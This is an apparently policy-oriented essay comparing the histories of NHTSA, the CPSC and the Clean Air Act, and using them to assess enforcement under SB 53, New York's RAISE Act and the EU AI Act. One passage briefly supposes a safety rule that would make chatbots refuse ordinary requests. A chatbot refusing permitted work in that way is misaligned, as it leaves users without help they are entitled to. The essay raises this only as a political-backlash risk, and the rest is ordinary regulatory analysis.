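The Chrysler ruling also left in place an alternative to airbags called the ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until people fastened their seat belts. Lee Iacocca of Ford had championed the device, and NHTSA had at first opposed it. When it appeared in 1974 models, many angry drivers complained to Congress. Safety campaigners estimated that interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year, but in October 1974 Congress banned NHTSA from requiring either interlocks or any seat belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

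The same 1974 law made recalls easier. It doubled fines and let NHTSA subpoena records and inspect factories. Judges were also more lenient toward NHTSA on recalls, requiring it to show only that a safety-related part had failed in more than a handful of cars, even if nobody had crashed. Manufacturers recalled about 15 million vehicles from 1966 to 1970 and more than 39 million from 1976 to 1980.

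Recalls could not replace standards, because few crashes result from defects. In a survey NHTSA reported to Congress in 2008, the condition of the vehicle accounted for 130 of 5,471 crashes, or 2.4%. Standards can require equipment, such as collapsible steering columns, that protects drivers whatever caused the crash.

NHTSA returned to writing rules around 2000, but Mashaw and Harfst found that the new rules mostly required technology that manufacturers were already installing. One example is the 2007 rule on electronic stability control, which helps prevent rollovers.

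In *The Road to Transportation Justice*, Saylor describes what this approach missed. In 2003 senators heard that rollovers of sport utility vehicles and pickup trucks killed about 2,000 people a year, and mismatched collisions between these vehicles and smaller cars killed about 2,000 more. Congress ordered a rule on rollovers, but NHTSA left the mismatched collisions to voluntary industry standards. In 2016 pickups were still 158% more likely than cars to kill the occupants of a car they hit. Buyers will pay for features that protect themselves, but they have less reason to pay for a stranger's safety. Most people whom a frontier AI model might endanger are not its customers, so standards based on what customers already want would probably protect them poorly.

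### Whether NHTSA really retreated

The law professor Cary Coglianese told a Senate subcommittee (*Testimony of Cary Coglianese*, 2013) that the evidence did not support the claim that court defeats in 1972 had made NHTSA retreat from issuing rules. The agency issued an average of 56 rules a year from 1973 to 1976, slightly more than in the four years before 1972. Its proposals fell sharply only after Congress banned the interlock. Coglianese found just 23 court decisions on challenges to car safety rules since 1967, and NHTSA had won 61% of them outright. Even after the Chrysler decision, it took the agency only about nine months to reissue the rule with new test dummy specifications.

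Coglianese also argued that manufacturers started many of the recalls themselves, and that recalls begun by NHTSA did not rise steadily after its victories in court. He accepted that rulemaking declined after 1976 but preferred other explanations for it: NHTSA had already written rules for most parts of a car, the public had become less supportive, and the agency's budget had been falling since 1972.

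His evidence on cost is less convincing. Safety rules added an average of $760 to the price of a car in 1991–2001, compared with $268 in 1968–78, after adjusting for inflation. But the NHTSA figures that Mashaw and Harfst cite attribute almost all of the increase after 1974 to two requirements, airbags and better side-impact protection, and Congress itself had ordered airbags in every new car. A count of rules has a similar weakness, because it gives a minor amendment the same weight as a demand for new technology.

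Coglianese is therefore more persuasive about why the change happened than about whether it did. NHTSA kept writing rules, but few were as demanding as the early passive-restraint standard. The timing suggests that angry drivers mattered more than judges. AI campaigners could face a similar backlash if a safety rule made chatbots refuse ordinary requests, but users would hardly notice a rule that made developers test their models before release.

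### How many lives safer cars saved

The Center for Auto Safety's estimate of 3.5 million lives saved since 1966 assumes that without the 1966 laws and the measures that followed, the death rate would have stayed at 5.50 for every 100 million miles driven. The actual rate fell to 1.07 by 2014. Nader (2015), in *Your Safety and Your Congress in 1965 and Now*, quotes the centre's director, Clarence Ditlow, explaining the calculation.

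Americans drove about three trillion miles in 2014. The table shows how other assumptions would change the estimate for that year alone. The 2% and 3% declines are only illustrations.

| Death rate without the laws | Expected deaths in 2014 | Lives saved in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays at 5.50** | 165,000 | 133,000 |
| **Falls 2% a year** | 63,000 | 30,000 |
| **Falls 3% a year** | 38,000 | 6,000 |

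Deaths per mile had fallen by more than 4% a year between the early 1920s and the late 1950s, so assuming no further progress without the laws tends to overstate their effect. But the decline had stalled by the early 1960s, and nobody knows when it would have resumed. The 3.5 million also covers everything that made driving safer after 1966, including better roads, not just the car standards.

NHTSA's own 2004 study, which Mashaw and Harfst examine, gives a much lower number. It credits safety technology with saving 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002. The death rate for people in cars and light trucks fell from 4.57 in 1966 to 1.25 in 2002, but NHTSA estimated that the rate would have fallen to 2.18 without the technology. Mashaw and Harfst conclude that nearly three-quarters of the improvement would have happened anyway.

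Still, the same figures imply that by 2002 the technology was preventing about 43% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. It is harder to say how much of this the law achieved. Manufacturers had introduced all 18 of the life-saving car technologies before NHTSA required them, and 14 were already in at least half of new cars. The first standards, which Congress had told the agency to base on existing practice, covered nine of those 14. Seat belts saved the most lives, largely because states later made people wear them.

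Safer cars probably saved several hundred thousand lives by 2002, though we don't know how many of those lives were saved because of the 1966 law. The law would still be very successful even if the true number of lives saved is far below 3.5 million.

### The product safety agency

The CPSC could start from the temporary commission's list of dangerous products. But it opened in May 1973 and had issued only three safety standards under its main law by the end of June 1977. GAO's *The Consumer Product Safety Commission Needs To Issue Safety Standards Faster* (1977), an audit for Congress, blamed inadequate information about injuries, poor guidance for the people writing standards, and the lack of a system for setting priorities.

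Enforcement was also poor. In 1976 GAO found that the CPSC did not know whether companies were obeying its safety requirements. Another GAO audit covered 36.4 million defective products that companies had reported or the CPSC had identified by June 1977. The CPSC estimated that only 18% of them had been corrected.

In 1981 Congress limited the CPSC's power to set mandatory standards (Claims Journal, 2007). The agency now had to rely on a voluntary industry standard if the standard would adequately reduce the danger and most companies were likely to follow it. A decade earlier, the temporary commission had concluded that voluntary standards could not protect the public.

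The agency also shrank.

| Year | CPSC staff |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 900 |
| 1980 | 978 |
| August 1987 | 502 |
| 2007 | 420 |
| 2011 (planned) | 576 |

The figures for 1977, 1980 and 2007 come from Mulock (2008), in *Consumer Product Safety Commission*. The others come from GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1988) and Center for Progressive Reform's *The Human Costs of Pander*. Adjusted for inflation, the agency's 1996 budget was a third of its 1976 budget, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Product Safety Regulator May Lack Resources to Implement New Mandates, Safeguards*. Congress weakened the agency by cutting its budget, which drew much less publicity than repealing the 1972 Act would have.

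Mulock notes that consumer groups complained about the cuts for decades but made little headway until 2007. That year companies recalled large numbers of Chinese-made toys because of lead paint, loose magnets and beads containing a toxic chemical. In December the House voted 407 to 0 to strengthen the agency, and a reform became law the following August. It required independent testing of children's products, tightened limits on lead, raised the maximum fine from about $1.8 million to $15 million and let state attorneys general enforce federal standards in court. As in 1966, a scandal helped reformers get much of what they already wanted.

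The recovery did not last. According to USAFacts, the CPSC spent $154 million in 2025, down from $176.7 million in 1980 after adjusting for inflation, although the American population had grown by about half. In May 2025 the agency's three Democratic commissioners voted to keep out representatives of the Department of Government Efficiency, who wanted to dismiss some of the agency's staff. President Trump fired all three that month.

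A judge reinstated the fired CPSC commissioners, but an appeals court upheld the firings in September 2026, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026). In June the Supreme Court had ruled in a separate case that Trump could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The rulings removed much of the independence that supporters of the 1972 Act had won for the CPSC.

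The CPSC lacked a quorum until 8 September 2026, when a second new commissioner took office, according to the CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026) reports that former staff fear the agency is weaker than ever after more than a year of cuts. The CPSC replies that its enforcement has set records and that its inspector general has praised recent improvements in management. Both accounts could be partly true, since an agency can lose staff while its management improves.

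### Why the Clean Air Act worked better

The Clean Air Act of 1970 made it harder for officials to do nothing. Daniels and colleagues recount that William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the EPA, wanted companies to see the agency as a "gorilla in the closet". In May 1972 he refused to give carmakers an extra year to meet the 1975 emission limits, because they had not proved that the necessary technology was unavailable.

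An appeals court made Ruckelshaus reconsider, and in 1973 he granted the extra year. Congress then added further delays, and the industry did not fully meet the original targets until the early 1980s. The deadline still changed the cars, because Ruckelshaus had set interim limits strict enough that most 1975 models had catalytic converters, which turn exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases.

Other people kept pressing the EPA to act. Muskie's subcommittee called EPA officials to hearings in 1971 and 1972 and accused the administration of hesitating. Citizens could sue if the agency failed to carry out a duty, as the Natural Resources Defense Council did over lead. In 1976 Malcolm Wilkey, a federal appeals judge, wrote that the courts had done more than Congress or the EPA to put the Act into effect.

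Outside pressure could also produce unworkable orders. When a court demanded that Los Angeles meet the air quality deadline, Ruckelshaus proposed taking 80% of the city's cars off the road. Reporters laughed, and he told them, "It's not a joke." He expected the plan to lead to some relief from the deadline, and it did.

David Schoenbrod, a former Natural Resources Defense Council lawyer, came to think the Act was a mistake. In *Goals Statutes or Rules Statutes* (1982), he argued that Congress had promised everyone healthy air but left the EPA, which had too little power and money, to decide who should pay for it. Firms often found it cheaper to hire lawyers and technicians to show compliance on paper than to cut pollution. He wanted Congress to write emission limits for major industries itself, as it had done for new cars. The catalytic converters support his argument, though the repeated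 delays show that companies can also lobby against limits written into law.

In 1997 the EPA estimated that without the Act, about 205,000 more Americans would have died early in 1990 alone. The estimate assumes that pollution controls would have stayed as they were in 1970, though some states would surely have tightened their rules anyway. The Center for Auto Safety's estimate has the same kind of weakness. Even if the true figure is half the EPA's, the Act achieved far more than the CPSC could plausibly claim.

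### What made enforcement stronger

Writing numbers and dates into the law helped in two ways. Carmakers could not ask a court to reject the 90% emissions cut as unreasonable, because Congress had chosen it. They also had to prove that they needed more time, whereas NHTSA had to persuade judges that each new standard it set was practical.

It also helped when outsiders could challenge an agency for doing nothing. GAO could criticise the CPSC for producing three standards in four years, but it could not force the agency to issue more. Under the Clean Air Act, a lawsuit could lead a court to order the agency to act by a deadline.

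Neither feature helps much without money, staff and information. NHTSA's vehicle safety budget was $194 million in fiscal 2020, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Safer Vehicles and Highways* (2021), or about 67 cents per registered vehicle. An agency that small depends heavily on what companies report. Three agencies are too few to show how much each feature mattered, and the EPA also had a much larger staff and strong public support in its early years.

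### How the AI laws compare

Congress has not passed a frontier AI safety law, so no federal agency enforces one. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act, which also covers American developers that sell in Europe, gives regulators more power than either state law does.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
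| **Who enforces it** | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| **Specialist staff** | The law creates no enforcement team | The new office | More than 125 in 2025, covering all the office's work |
| **Information** | Safety plans, incident reports, summaries of some risk assessments | Safety plans, incident reports | Can demand documents and test models |
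| **Can regulators order a model off the market?** | No | No | Yes |
| **Maximum fine** | $1m per violation | $1m, or $3m for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher |

The American fines are small for the companies they cover. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the smallest that the main duties cover, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours, and one with revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in less than half an hour. Fines for several violations could add up, and a company might want to avoid the publicity of a lawsuit, but the money alone would not make a large developer delay a release.

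Neither state law contains a technical limit like the 90% emissions cut, so enforcement depends on how each company words its own safety plan. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its plan seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the plan required them only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Only the attorney general can enforce that part of the law, so the Midas Project could not sue OpenAI, though a rule like the Clean Air Act's would have let it do so.

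California has better information than the CPSC had in 1976. Developers must send the state incident reports and regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But developers write the summaries themselves, and SB 53 gives the state no power to run its own tests on a model. Officials may struggle to tell whether a summary leaves something out unless an employee warns them.

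One advantage of the state laws over a federal agency is that voters in California and New York elect their attorneys general, and a president cannot fire them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the decision to suspend a dangerous model would belong to the Secretary of Commerce, who serves at the president's pleasure. Giving that decision to an independent commission would offer less protection than it once did, now that the courts have let the president fire commissioners. A federal law that stopped states from enforcing their own safety rules would block the officials best able to act when a president did not want to.
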